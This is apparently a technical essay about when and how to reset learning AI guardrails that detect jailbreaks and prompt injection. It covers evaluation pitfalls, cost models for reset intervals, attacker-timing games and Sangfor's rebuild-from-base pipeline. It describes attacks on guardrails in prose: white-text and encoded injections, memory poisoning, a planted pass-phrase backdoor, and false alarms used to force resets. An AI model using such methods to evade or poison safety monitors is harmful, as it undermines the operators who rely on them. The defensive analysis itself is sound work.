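Methods have improved since. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached 66.3% on 100 EMBER families without storing any old samples, compared with 88.5% for full retraining. Its forgetting score was only 0.6 percentage points, but that score measures only the loss of what the classifier had learned, so most of the 22-point gap probably comes from families it never learned well. A low forgetting score is therefore weak evidence of good protection unless the operator also reports how many attacks the defender catches.

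### How a test can mislead

If a reset leaves a guardrail unable to detect one of 12 attack types, its average detection rate across the types falls by at most 8.3 points. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a jailbreak detector that reads a language model's internal signals. On one model, the detector caught an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks across 12 families, but only 0.2% in a family that appends a specially built string to the request.

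Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced some of the detector's malicious reference examples with attacks from the missing family. Detection of that family rose to 100%, while the average for the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator should therefore report detection rates for each attack type separately and retest every type after repairing detection of one. New versions of guardrails can have the same weakness. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that they did not consistently improve on common risks.

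Tests also mislead when they mix past and future. Kan and colleagues scored two Android malware detectors in two ways. When they shuffled all five years of apps together before splitting them into training and test sets, the F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When they trained on 2014 and tested on later years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Shuffling had let the detectors train on relatives of the malware in the test. The researchers propose three rules:

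1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Harmless and malicious test cases must come from the same period.
3. The share of malicious cases in the test must be realistic, which for Android apps they put at about 10%.

Without the second rule, a detector may learn to tell time periods apart. If the bank tested June attacks alongside harmless messages from January, a guardrail could score well by checking which messages mention Christmas spending.

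Prompt-injection detectors, which look for hostile instructions in a model's input, show a similar gap. The classifier in Akhi's *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random split of the data but 75.5% on a test made up mostly of attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2-point gap between a guardrail's results on public benchmark prompts and on new ones.

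This error would make the bank overestimate how much protection the reset removes. The June guardrail was trained on the spring's attacks, so it may recognise those exact messages but not be very good at catching new ones. The bank could freeze the guardrail on 1 June, then test it and the baseline version on attacks that arrive later that month, after removing near-copies of earlier messages.

A test without harmless traffic also makes a reset look more harmful than it is. Akhi added 24 attacks of two withheld types, some encoded in formats such as base64, to a classifier's training data. Detection of attacks in unfamiliar encodings rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts handled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3% because the classifier had seen no harmless examples in such forms. Resetting it would lose 73 points of detection and regain 83 points on harmless prompts,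 and an attack-only test would measure only the loss. The comparison used 50 attacks and 50 harmless prompts, all artificial, but the toy guardrail had the same kind of trouble with customers' log files.

A test set needs more than a few harmless messages, because a high share of malicious ones can inflate the F1 score. Two-thirds of Akhi's main test set was malicious, and a rule that labeled every message malicious got a higher F1 score (79.5%) than the trained classifier (77.9%). Kan and colleagues raised one detector's F1 score from 0.39 to 0.80 just by increasing the share of malware in the test from 10% to 90%.

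The harmless messages should also come from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. The false refusal rate from the January guardrail's approval tests may therefore poorly predict how many of June's customers it would block.

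### Estimating the cost of the June reset

Case-by-case results show what the reset would lose, but some losses matter more than others. For each attack type, the bank can estimate

cost = *a* × (*j* − *b*) × *m*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in the month after the reset, *j* and *b* are the shares that the June guardrail and the baseline catch, and *m* is the cost of a miss. The expected number of attempts includes the chance that the attack doesn't return at all. For white text, the bank assumes a 60% chance of 50 attempts, which gives 30.

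All the numbers below are invented, and they assume that the guardrail learns nothing new during the month:

| Attack type | Expected attempts | June catches | January catches | Cost of a miss | Cost of the reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White text in statements | 30 | 95% | 10% | $2,000 | $51,000 |
| Requests split across messages | 100 | 80% | 30% | $300 | $15,000 |
| Commands in encoded strings | 2.5 | 90% | 5% | $2,000 | $4,250 |
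| Older jailbreaks | 200 | 70% | 90% | $500 | −$20,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | **$50,250** |

The bank counts a missed split request as less harmful because it expects its chatbot to refuse most of them even without the guardrail. For the older jailbreaks, the loss of protection is negative because the June guardrail has become worse at catching them and the reset fixes that.

The bank calculates the cost of blocking harmless messages in the same way. If it receives 100,000 harmless messages a month, and the January guardrail blocks 0.8% of them while the June guardrail blocks 0.5%, the reset causes 300 more false refusals a month. At $5 each, these add $1,500, which brings the total to $51,750.

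Averaged over all the expected attempts, detection falls by only about 11 points, from 75% to 64%. White text makes up less than a tenth of the attempts but accounts for nearly all of the net cost. Detection of encoded strings falls just as far as detection of white text, but encoded strings add little to the cost because the bank expects few of them. If the bank could restore only the white-text lesson, without side effects, the reset would cost it about $750.

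The estimate is rough, and the bank should check which inputs change it most. Suppose it measured the January guardrail on 20 white-text attacks. A guardrail with a true catch rate of 10% would catch between zero and four of them in about 96% of tests, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. That would put the white-text cost between $45,000 and $57,000. The chance of return matters more. If it is 20% instead of 60%, the cost falls to $17,000. The bank can estimate the catch rate more precisely by testing more attacks, but it needs evidence about attackers to do the same for the chance of return.

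The sum also leaves out some of the reset's benefits. The older jailbreaks measure only the drift that makes the guardrail miss attacks. If the guardrail had also started to treat some customers unfairly or approve actions outside its limits, the bank would need separate tests to find that and would have to weigh it against the $51,750.

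## Choosing when to reset

The bank estimated the cost of its June reset at about $51,750, nearly all of it from attacks that the January guardrail would miss. It can't afford to reset every week, but the longer it waits, the further the guardrail drifts. The best interval depends on how the cost of a reset compares with the harm from drift.

### A simple model

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each reset costs *R*, which covers the attacks that get through until the guardrail has relearned. After a reset the guardrail starts to drift, and each day adds *d* to the daily harm. After *T* days the daily harm is *dT*, so it averages *dT*/2 over the interval. Spreading the cost of the reset over the same *T* days gives

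average daily cost = *R*/*T* + *dT*/2.

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at

*T* = √(2*R*/*d*).

Suppose that *R* = 40 and *d* = 0.2, in thousands of dollars. The best interval is 20 days, and the average cost is $4,000 a day. If the bank has saved its knowledge of the spring's attacks, the guardrail relearns them quickly and *R* falls to 2.5. The best interval then falls to 5 days and the average cost to $1,000 a day.

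| Average daily cost | Reset every 5 days | Every 20 days | Every 40 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *R* = 40 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| *R* = 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Saving threat knowledge nearly halves the cost even if the bank still resets every 20 days. Resetting every 5 days then halves it again, because drift has less time to build up. Preserving threat knowledge therefore also helps control drift, by making frequent resets affordable.

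At the best interval, the harm from drift on the last day (0.2 × 20 = 4) equals the average daily harm from drift and resets combined. A bank that can measure the harm from drift could reset when it reaches that level instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Where the model breaks down

Drift can happen suddenly, for instance when an attacker poisons the guardrail's memory. Suppose this has a 1% chance of happening each day and then causes harm of 20 a day until the next reset. The expected daily harm still grows by about 0.2 each day, so the formula still gives an interval of roughly 20 days. But if an alarm detects the change within a day, the bank needs to reset only about once in 100 days. The average daily loss is then 0.4 from resets and 0.2 from harm, or 0.6 in total instead of about 4. False alarms reduce this advantage because each one triggers a full reset, and one every 12 days would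 cancel it.

Some changes cause no harm until an attacker activates them, which is a reason to set a maximum interval between resets regardless of measured drift. For example, a guardrail might have learned to pass any message that contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests wouldn't include the phrase, so measured drift would be near zero and the formula would give a very long reset interval. A scheduled reset removes the change even if nobody has found it, provided it isn't in the baseline or in the knowledge the bank carries across.

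The two costs can also be hard to compare, since harm such as unfair treatment of customers has no obvious price in dollars. Fortunately, the chosen interval can work reasonably well even when the estimates are poor. If the true *d* is 0.8, four times the bank's guess, resetting every 20 days costs 10 a day, while the ideal interval of 10 days costs 8. But averages are a poor guide to harm that the bank couldn't accept even once. For that kind of harm, the bank should decide how much drift it can tolerate and reset before the guardrail drifts that far.

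### Why an ageing baseline makes resets dearer

*R*, which the formula treats as fixed, grows if the bank keeps restoring the same January copy. In July that copy lacks six months of threats, and by the next January it lacks twelve. After each reset, the guardrail must relearn all of them, including those it relearned after the last reset. Sangfor had 15 new threat scenarios to add to its guardrail in one quarter, and at that pace a year-old baseline would lack about 60.

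Suppose the growing gap adds 0.4 to *R* for every day since the bank sealed the baseline, while *d* stays at 0.2:

| Age of baseline | Cost of a reset | Best interval | Average daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 days | 10 | 10 days | 2 |
| 100 days | 40 | 20 days | 4 |
| 400 days | 160 | 40 days | 8 |

The bank ends up resetting less often and paying more, even though it picks the best interval each time. Eventually, relearning may take longer than the interval between resets, so that the guardrail never finishes relearning before the next reset.

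The steady growth of *R* is an assumption. *R* counts only threats that attackers still use, so it may level off as old attacks die out. The nearest evidence comes from detectors that nobody retrained, and their performance declined at very different rates. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained still caught most jailbreaks after nine months, while the Android detectors in *LAMDA* came to miss most malware over several years. Sealing a newer baseline closes the gap, but the bank has to approve that baseline carefully to avoid sealing in the drift as well.

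### What resets do to programs that learn by trial and error

The most controlled experiments on resets come from reinforcement learning, where researchers reset networks to help them learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that a program can learn too much from its earliest experience. They let a program controlling a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those points, then resumed normal training. The program still hadn't recovered after almost a million steps.

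In another experiment, a program that had trained too hard on its early data performed badly, but a fresh network given the same records learned quickly. The old network had lost the ability to learn from records that were good enough. Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset some or all of each network to random weights at intervals but kept the replay buffer, a store of past experience. On simulated control tasks, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, with resets up to 200,000 steps apart. Performance suffered badly when they also emptied the buffer.

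The buffer serves the same purpose as an attack archive would for the bank, and the quick recovery is an example of a small *R*. But the gains from resetting were largest when the programs trained many times on each piece of data, so a guardrail that gets only light fine-tuning probably has less to gain. The programs were also reset to random weights, so the experiments don't test a return to approved behaviour.

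*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) proposed continual backpropagation to counter the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues describe. The method reinitialises selected parts of the network throughout training, replacing one large reset with many small ones. But it selects the parts that contribute least, so it could leave a drifted part of a guardrail in place if that part contributes a great deal.

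A program that has just been fully reset performs badly if it has to act immediately. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Da Silva (2025), in *Addressing the Plasticity-Stability Dilemma in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with AltNet, a pair of networks that take turns. One acts while the other learns from the first one's experience and a shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and the other takes over, so a reset network always trains before it acts again.

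They compared AltNet with three alternatives on four simulated control tasks, using either one or four training updates per step. The scores are averages over the whole of training:

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resets | 430 | 409 |
| Ordinary full resets | 467 | 565 |
| Several networks reset in turn, any of which may act | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

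Ordinary resets sometimes did worse than none, scoring 530 compared with 616 on one running task with one update per step. AltNet avoided the sharp drops, but its performance fell when the researchers cut the buffer from a million records to 400,000, and when they stopped resetting partway through. The reset schedule was fixed, and Maheshwari and colleagues leave the choice of a better one to future work.

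The bank could borrow the idea by restoring the January guardrail on a separate machine, training it there on archived attacks, and switching over once it catches them. This would need computing power for two guardrails. The bank would also have to control what the restored copy learns from. If it learned from the current guardrail's verdicts, it would pick up the same laxness, a problem that doesn't arise in a running task with a fixed reward.

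Plasticity loss may also be less common than these experiments suggest. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* describes a network that had to learn new random labels for the same images in each round. When the labels changed all at once, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the labels changed in steps of 2%, but still declined with steps of 50%. The paper's networks were small, with about 11 million parameters in one case, so the result may not carry over to a language-model guardrail.

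Some attacks change gradually, like the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied, while others are new, like the bank's first white-text attack. But the Liu and Mou experiments also preserved plasticity by mixing examples from old and new tasks in slowly changing proportions. The bank could do this without resetting anything, which makes plasticity an even weaker reason to reset.

### Attackers who know the schedule

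van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied reset timing as a game in which a defender and an attacker both want to control one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fee. Neither knows who has control until it makes a move of its own. A player's score is the share of time it has control minus its average spending on moves.

The best reset schedule depends on what the attacker can find out. Against an attacker who gets no feedback, evenly spaced resets with a random starting time work better than resets at random intervals of the same average length. But an attacker who learns when the last reset happened can work out an evenly spaced schedule and attack just after each reset.

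Suppose an attacker can poison the bank's guardrail once every 20 days. If the bank resets every 20 days and the attacker strikes an hour after each reset, the poison is in place for 479 of every 480 hours. If the bank resets at completely unpredictable times that average 20 days apart, the same attacker keeps the poison in place about 63% of the time.

Randomizing the gaps between resets raises the average cost from 4 to 6 a day in the model with *R* = 40, because drift does more harm in the long gaps than the short gaps save. Van Dijk and colleagues found in their experiments that the defender did better by waiting a fixed time and then a random one than by using purely random gaps. If the bank waited 10 days and then a random time averaging another 10, its average cost would be 4.5 a day.

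Random timing helps less if the attacker can see that a reset has happened. Someone who has stolen a password can detect a change by trying to log in, and an attacker could likewise send the bank one white-text statement a day. When one gets through, the attacker learns that the bank has reset its guardrail and that other old attacks may work again. FlipIt leaves this out, because a defender's move in the game never makes the next attack easier. FlipIt also treats control as all or nothing, although an attacker who has planted one false memory in a guardrail controls only part of it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps this rule.

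FlipIt's most useful lesson for the bank is that a defender can make attacking unprofitable by moving often enough, but that this is worthwhile only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. Saving knowledge lowers *R*, which brings the bank closer to that position. To set the exact timing, a defender needs detailed knowledge of the attacker. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) addresses this limitation with a defender that learns the timing from limited feedback during the game. The bank could get such feedback by measuring how much each retired guardrail had drifted, and adjust the next interval accordingly.

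### Restarts that leave the hole open

Restarting a compromised server evicts the intruder but doesn't fix the flaw the intruder used. Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, added this problem to FlipIt. In their version, an attack takes a random amount of time, and an attacker who has succeeded once tends to succeed faster afterwards. The defender can "take", which evicts the attacker, or "morph", which also makes what the attacker has learned useless. Jones and colleagues expect a morph to require more resources.

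Suppose breaking into the guardrail takes an average of 30 days the first time and 2 days after that, and the bank resets every 20 days. An intruder who can reuse the old route controls the guardrail about 90% of the time. If the bank also closes the route at every reset, this falls to about 27%. Even so, Jones and colleagues found that morphs aren't always worthwhile when the aim is to deter attackers. The best policy can jump from never using them to using them as often as possible.

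Resetting a learning defender may also reopen security holes that the running version has closed. If the guardrail learned in May to block the kind of message attackers use to poison its memory, restoring the January copy lets those messages through again. Before resetting, the bank should therefore find out how the intruder got in and block that route with a control outside the guardrail.

### Resetting on an alarm

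Most systems designed to keep working during an intrusion restore their machines on a schedule. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes the earlier systems it reviews as using either fixed periods or rules of thumb. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, tested a more responsive method on a web service that ran as several copies. For each copy, a controller used security alerts to estimate the probability of a compromise, and it restored the copy when the estimate passed a threshold. The researchers attacked the service with ten types of intrusion. With three copies at the start and one-minute time steps, the results were:

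| Method | Delay before recovery | Service available | Time steps with a recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore every 25 steps | 8.6 steps | 93% | 4% |
| Restore every 15 steps | 6.1 steps | 97% | 6.5% |
| Restore on an alarm | 1.4 steps | 99% | 9% |

The alarm led to more restores than either schedule, but they were much more timely. The method can include scheduled restores as a backstop, and Hammar and Stadler proved that the alarm threshold should then rise as the next scheduled restore approaches. If a restore is due tomorrow, the bank needs stronger evidence to justify one today.

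These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the researchers had already measured what alerts looked like on healthy and compromised copies. An operator rarely has such good data on value drift. Drift can also be too gradual to set off an alarm designed to detect sudden changes, as it was in Shao and colleagues' self-training run. The bank should compare its guardrail with the baseline on a fixed set of test cases, because comparing it with the previous day's version could miss slow drift.

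Hammar and Stadler warn that an attacker could use false alerts to trigger unnecessary restores. This is more dangerous for a learning defender than for a web server, because each reset deletes what the defender has learned about threats. An attacker who wanted white text to work again could try to make the guardrail look compromised so that it gets reset.

Sousa, Bessani and colleagues describe a partial solution in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*. If their system can tolerate *f* faulty copies, it restores a suspect copy early only when *f* + 1 copies report it, so at least one healthy copy must agree. The system restores the copy immediately if that many are certain of the fault, but waits for a reserved slot if some only suspect it, so that too many copies don't go offline together. The bank could similarly require a separate test to confirm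 an alarm before it deletes a season's learning.

### Staggered and partial resets

Sousa and colleagues' system also restores every copy periodically to remove dormant faults that no alarm has detected. It restores them in small groups to keep the service running. Their firewall needs at least 2*f* + *k* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* faulty ones while restoring *k* at a time, so it needs four copies to tolerate one fault while restoring one copy at a time. With a slot reserved for an emergency restore alongside each scheduled one, a full cycle through the four copies takes at least eight times as long as a single restore.

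The bank could run four guardrails and reset one every five days. If any one of them could block a message, the other three would still catch white-text attacks while the reset copy relearned. But false refusals would probably increase, because each guardrail would add its own mistakes. The design also relies on the copies failing independently, but four guardrails that learn from the same hurried staff would probably all become lax. The bank also can't use the usual method of bringing a restored machine up to date. In Hammar and Stadler's system, a restored copy takes its current state from the others, but in a guardrail this would transfer the drift along with the threat knowledge.

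A partial reset restores only part of the defender. Nikishin and colleagues got the best results by resetting the last of five layers for one algorithm, the last three of seven for another, and the whole network for a third. They chose these parts to improve performance, so the results don't show which part of a guardrail has drifted.

| Timing or type | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
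| Fixed | Limits how long any change can last | Attackers can learn the schedule |
| Random | Harder to predict | Long gaps let drift build up |
| Triggered | Responds quickly and avoids needless resets | Depends on good alarms, which attackers may set off |
| Staggered | Some copies keep recent knowledge | Needs spare copies, which may drift together |
| Partial | Deletes less knowledge | May miss some of the drift |

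Partial resets work best alongside occasional full ones. Suppose a partial reset costs 2.5 and removes nine-tenths of the drift, leaving the tenth that is in weights it doesn't change. That tenth raises the daily harm by 0.02 each day, so after 200 days without a full reset it alone costs the bank 4 a day. Applying the formula separately to each kind of drift gives a partial reset about every 5 days and a full one about every 63 days. This schedule costs about 2.2 a day, compared with 4 for full resets alone.

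## Rebuilding from the baseline with archived attacks

Partial resets can't fully replace complete ones, so the bank needs a way to recover threat knowledge after a complete reset. The simplest way is to store that knowledge as data instead of weights. The bank archives labelled examples of every attack. When it resets the guardrail, it discards the June version and trains a new one on the archive, always starting from the same model.

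Rebuilding from the baseline is an extreme form of replay. A rebuilt model starts without anything learned after the baseline, so it has to relearn all of that from the archive.

### How Sangfor rebuilds its guardrail

Sangfor has updated its production guardrail this way since April 2026, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes each step. The guardrail is a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Each update addresses one new threat that the deployed version missed.

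A round begins when Sangfor's blue team, its in-house defenders, confirms that a threat is real. The team learns of new jailbreak techniques from client feedback, its own test attacks, recent papers and security forums. New kinds of harmful content are harder to spot because the messages look ordinary. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that updates only when inputs look anomalous, never adapted to either of two new kinds of misinformation. Sangfor mostly hears about new kinds of harmful content from customers, but it also runs a program that measures how far each message is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. If at least 30 unusually distant messages resemble one another, the program passes them to the team. The team then writes a description of the threat, including what doesn't count, and attaches at least 30 real cases. This takes about two hours.

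Over the next five hours, several large language models turn that description into about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out the rewriting rules behind the real cases and apply them to plain requests from a labelled pool of more than 100,000. One technique rewrites requests in classical Chinese, so the models rewrite harmless requests the same way to teach the guardrail that classical Chinese isn't suspicious in itself. Akhi's classifier had not learned this kind of lesson about encoded text. For a new harmful topic, the harmless examples all closely resemble harmful ones. A request for a betting strategy might appear alongside a question about how banks detect illegal money flows.

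The system next takes about three hours to check the labels and choose which examples to keep. The guardrail in service judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps every hard example and a limited number of easy ones, with proportionally more from whichever label the guardrail already handles better. For gambling, it kept 2,080 hard examples and 660 easy ones. A guardrail trained on this selection did slightly better than one trained on all 4,000 examples, while one trained on the hard examples alone did much worse.

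Sangfor then discards the current weights and trains a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the general-purpose model that every version is built on, using everything it has kept from every round so far. This takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. One passage in the paper describes the current guardrail as the starting point, but the training section and the experimental settings both specify the base model.

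### The rule for release

Sangfor decides whether to release the new version by its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. If a guardrail correctly blocks *TP* harmful messages, wrongly blocks *FP* harmless ones and misses *FN* harmful ones, then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Sangfor multiplies this by 100. Its gambling test has 357 harmful messages and 399 harmless ones. Version 0, the guardrail in service at the end of March, caught 152 of the harmful messages, missed the other 205, and wrongly blocked 71 of the harmless ones. Its score was 100 × (2 × 152) / (2 × 152 + 71 + 205), or about 52.

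The formula does not count harmless messages that the guardrail correctly lets through. On role-play requests, version 0 scored 84 because it caught nearly all the harmful ones, even though it blocked about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

A new version has three possible outcomes:

- **Release.** It scores at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on every earlier threat is no more than 5 points below that of the version in service.
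- **Start again.** It scores below 90 on the new threat, so the system generates new examples.
- **Repair.** In all other cases, it gets a further stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. It then takes the same test again.

If a threat fails twice, the system hands it to the blue team. Between April and June, 15 new threats needed attention and the system closed 14. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handle badly. A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the repair stage. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and handled three or four a month.

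The rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score on a threat could fall 5 points in every round and still pass each time. That hasn't happened so far. Version 6 scored within a point of the best result any version had achieved on each of the five earlier threats. An operator could prevent such a gradual decline by comparing each new version with the best earlier score on each threat.

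### What returning to version 0 would cost

Sangfor published scores for every version on six of the new threats, so it is possible to work out what a plain reset would lose:

| F1 score | Version 6 | Version 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 96.2 | 72.7 |
| False claims about territory | 99.1 | 21.6 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.2 | 61.0 |
| Help with gambling | 98.2 | 52.4 |
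| Role-play requests | 97.9 | 84.1 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 97.0 | 58.0 |
| **Average of the six** | **97.9** | **58.3** |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 86.8 | 85.3 |

Restoring version 0 would lower the guardrail's score by about 40 points on the new threats but by only 1.5 on the general benchmarks. An operator who checked the restored guardrail on standard public tests would conclude that the reset had done almost no damage.

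The 40-point figure probably exaggerates the loss on live traffic. Sangfor built these six tests largely from messages that its deployed guardrail had got wrong, so they contain few of the easy cases that version 0 would handle. The researchers also recreated three published jailbreak attacks that weren't in the training data. The average score on those would fall from 94 to 76. These three tests contain no harmless messages, so the scores convert directly into catch rates. Going back from version 6 to version 0 would cut the share of attacks caught from about 90% to about 62%, which is still a large loss for less than three months of learning.

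### Errors that survive a rebuild

Training each version from the base model keeps the effects of a bad round from carrying over in the weights. If version 4 had turned out to be lax, Sangfor could have dropped that round's examples and trained version 5 without the problem. This is an advantage over fine-tuning the same model month after month.

Rebuilding can't correct errors in the archive, however, so every later version will learn them again. If the bank archives the spring's messages with the labels its hurried staff gave them, the rebuilt guardrail will be lax too. Someone has to relabel the disputed messages before the rebuild. Attackers may also have planted records in the archive, so the bank needs to check where each one came from.

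Sangfor's selection step is less vulnerable to drift than it looks, because the current guardrail helps choose the examples but doesn't label them. If the guardrail has become too permissive, it will misclassify many harmful examples, and the system will keep all of those for training. As long as the labels are right, training on these examples pushes the next version back towards the correct behaviour.

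Sangfor's base model is a general-purpose language model that nobody approved as a guardrail, so it is not a baseline in the sense used for the bank. Everything that makes it a guardrail comes from the training data. An operator who rebuilds from such a model has to treat the archive as part of the value core, since changing the examples changes the defender's limits. The bank could instead start from the approved January guardrail and add the spring's attacks. It would need fewer examples, but it would also have to replay some of the January data to avoid overwriting the copy's earlier training.

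Rebuilding, like any retraining, can also introduce negative flips. Sangfor's scores on one recreated attack, which uses classical Chinese, ranged from 91.7 to 97.3 across versions 1 to 6, although the examples for that technique were available for every version. Sangfor's release rule could miss such flips because it doesn't check individual messages.

### Keeping the archive small

Sangfor keeps 50–70% of the examples it generates for each threat, or about 2,400. At 60 new threats a year, the archive would grow by roughly 144,000 examples a year, so each rebuild would take longer than the last. Version 0's original training data contained about 200,000 examples.

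One solution is to train on only part of the archive. Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025), in *MADAR*, tested how to choose that part for malware detectors. They found that malware varies a lot even within a family, so a few typical samples don't represent the family well. Their method gives each family a share of the selected samples, half of them typical and half unusual. To find the unusual ones, it splits the data at random and picks samples that end up alone after only a few splits.

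In one test, a classifier had to name the family of Windows malware. It began with 50 families and learned another 50 in ten updates. The table shows average accuracy when each family got an equal share:

| Old samples replayed at each update | Random choice | MADAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 51.9% | 66.4% |
| 1,000 | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The classifier scored 26.5% without any replay and 86.5% with all the old data. Careful selection helps most when the replay budget is tiny, such as 100 samples, which is only one or two per family.

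The advantage was smaller when a detector only had to classify Android apps as malicious or harmless. Replaying 50,000 samples gave 96.9% accuracy whether Rahman and colleagues chose them carefully or at random, compared with 97.3% for training on about 680,000. But the range was narrow, since a detector with no replay scored 94.4% and one that labeled every app harmless would have scored about 89%.

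For yes-or-no detection, giving each family a share in proportion to its size worked better than giving equal shares, which used too much of the budget on tiny families. Before copying this, the bank should consider how much harm each type of missed attack would do. Accuracy counts every sample equally, but a missed white-text attack harms the bank far more than a missed split request. If the bank drew 100 archived attacks in proportion to the traffic it expects, it would get about nine with white text and probably one or none with commands in encoded strings. Equal shares among its four attack types would give it 25 of each.

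The small budgets in the study might work less well for a reset, for two reasons. The detectors kept training from their current weights, so the old samples only had to refresh what they had already learned. A guardrail rebuilt from January hasn't been trained on the spring's attacks and will probably need more examples of each. The published procedure also keeps every old sample in a pool and selects from it again at each update. This saves training time, but the study doesn't show how well the method would work if the operator deleted the unselected samples.

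### Replaying generated examples

Some operators can't keep the old data. The bank's archive would contain customers' statements and messages, which privacy rules may require the bank to delete. Park, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MalCL*, avoided storing old samples by training a generator to imitate them. A second network learns to distinguish the imitations from real malware, which forces the generator to improve. The system then selects the imitations closest to the classifier's average representation of each malware family and mixes them into the next round of training.

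On the same kind of test with 100 Windows families, this method raised average accuracy from 27.5% without replay to 54.5%. Training on all the real data gave 88.7%. The method is a considerable improvement on earlier kinds of generated replay, which did no better than no replay, but it is still a poor substitute for real samples. According to Rahman and colleagues, even 100 well-chosen real samples work better.

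Accuracy also depended heavily on the order in which families arrived. It rose to 74% when Park and colleagues put the 50 largest families first. The lower figure is more realistic because a defender can't choose the order in which attackers invent attacks.

Keeping a generator also makes a clean reset harder, because the generator is itself a trained network and the bank would carry its learned weights across. At each update, the generator learns partly from its own earlier imitations, so its mistakes can build up like the defender's. The bank would also have to check that the generator doesn't reproduce real customers' details.

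Sangfor's method suggests a better option for text. The bank could keep a written description of each attack and about 30 cases with the personal details removed, then have a language model write new examples whenever the bank rebuilds from the baseline. People can read and approve a description, which they can't do with a generator's weights. The examples would still need checking, and the method would fail for attacks that the language model can't imitate well.

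### Archiving opponents instead of examples

Labelled examples are enough for a guardrail that only classifies messages, but a defender that acts needs practice against an attacker who reacts to what it does. The defender can replay records of its past encounters, though these go out of date as its behaviour changes.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in a language model that had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The defender learned from stored conversations by updating an adapter, and was never reset. The best of three training methods raised its success rate from 27% to 75%. With another method, the researchers varied how long they reused each conversation. Performance improved when they reused conversations until they were 25 training updates old. Beyond that, it became unstable because the older conversations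 came from a quite different version of the defender.

An operator can avoid this by archiving the attacker itself as a program that can be run again. The idea comes from competitive coevolution, in which two populations of programs improve by trying to beat each other. Each side can end up cycling through the same strategies because it forgets how to beat old ones. In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which saves the best programs from past generations and tests new ones against a sample of them. The archive needs variety as well as size, since the best programs from neighbouring generations tend to be alike.

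The largest test of archived opponents is the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a "league" that regularly saved frozen copies of its players. The main players played 35% of their games against current players and 50% against past ones. The other 15% were mostly against old main players they could no longer beat and old players trained to find the main players' weaknesses.

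The league chose past opponents by how hard they were to beat. If a player beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* = 2 and the player beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the player meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It never meets an opponent it always beats, which saves time but would be risky without rechecking the win rates, as the league did continually. The bank could likewise train its guardrail mostly on the archived attacks it misses, while regularly testing it on all of them.

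In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by each player's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Players that trained only against current opponents averaged 46%, compared with 71% for those that also faced past ones. The two groups' overall strength ratings were almost the same, at 1519 and 1540, so a test of average strength would not have revealed the forgetting.

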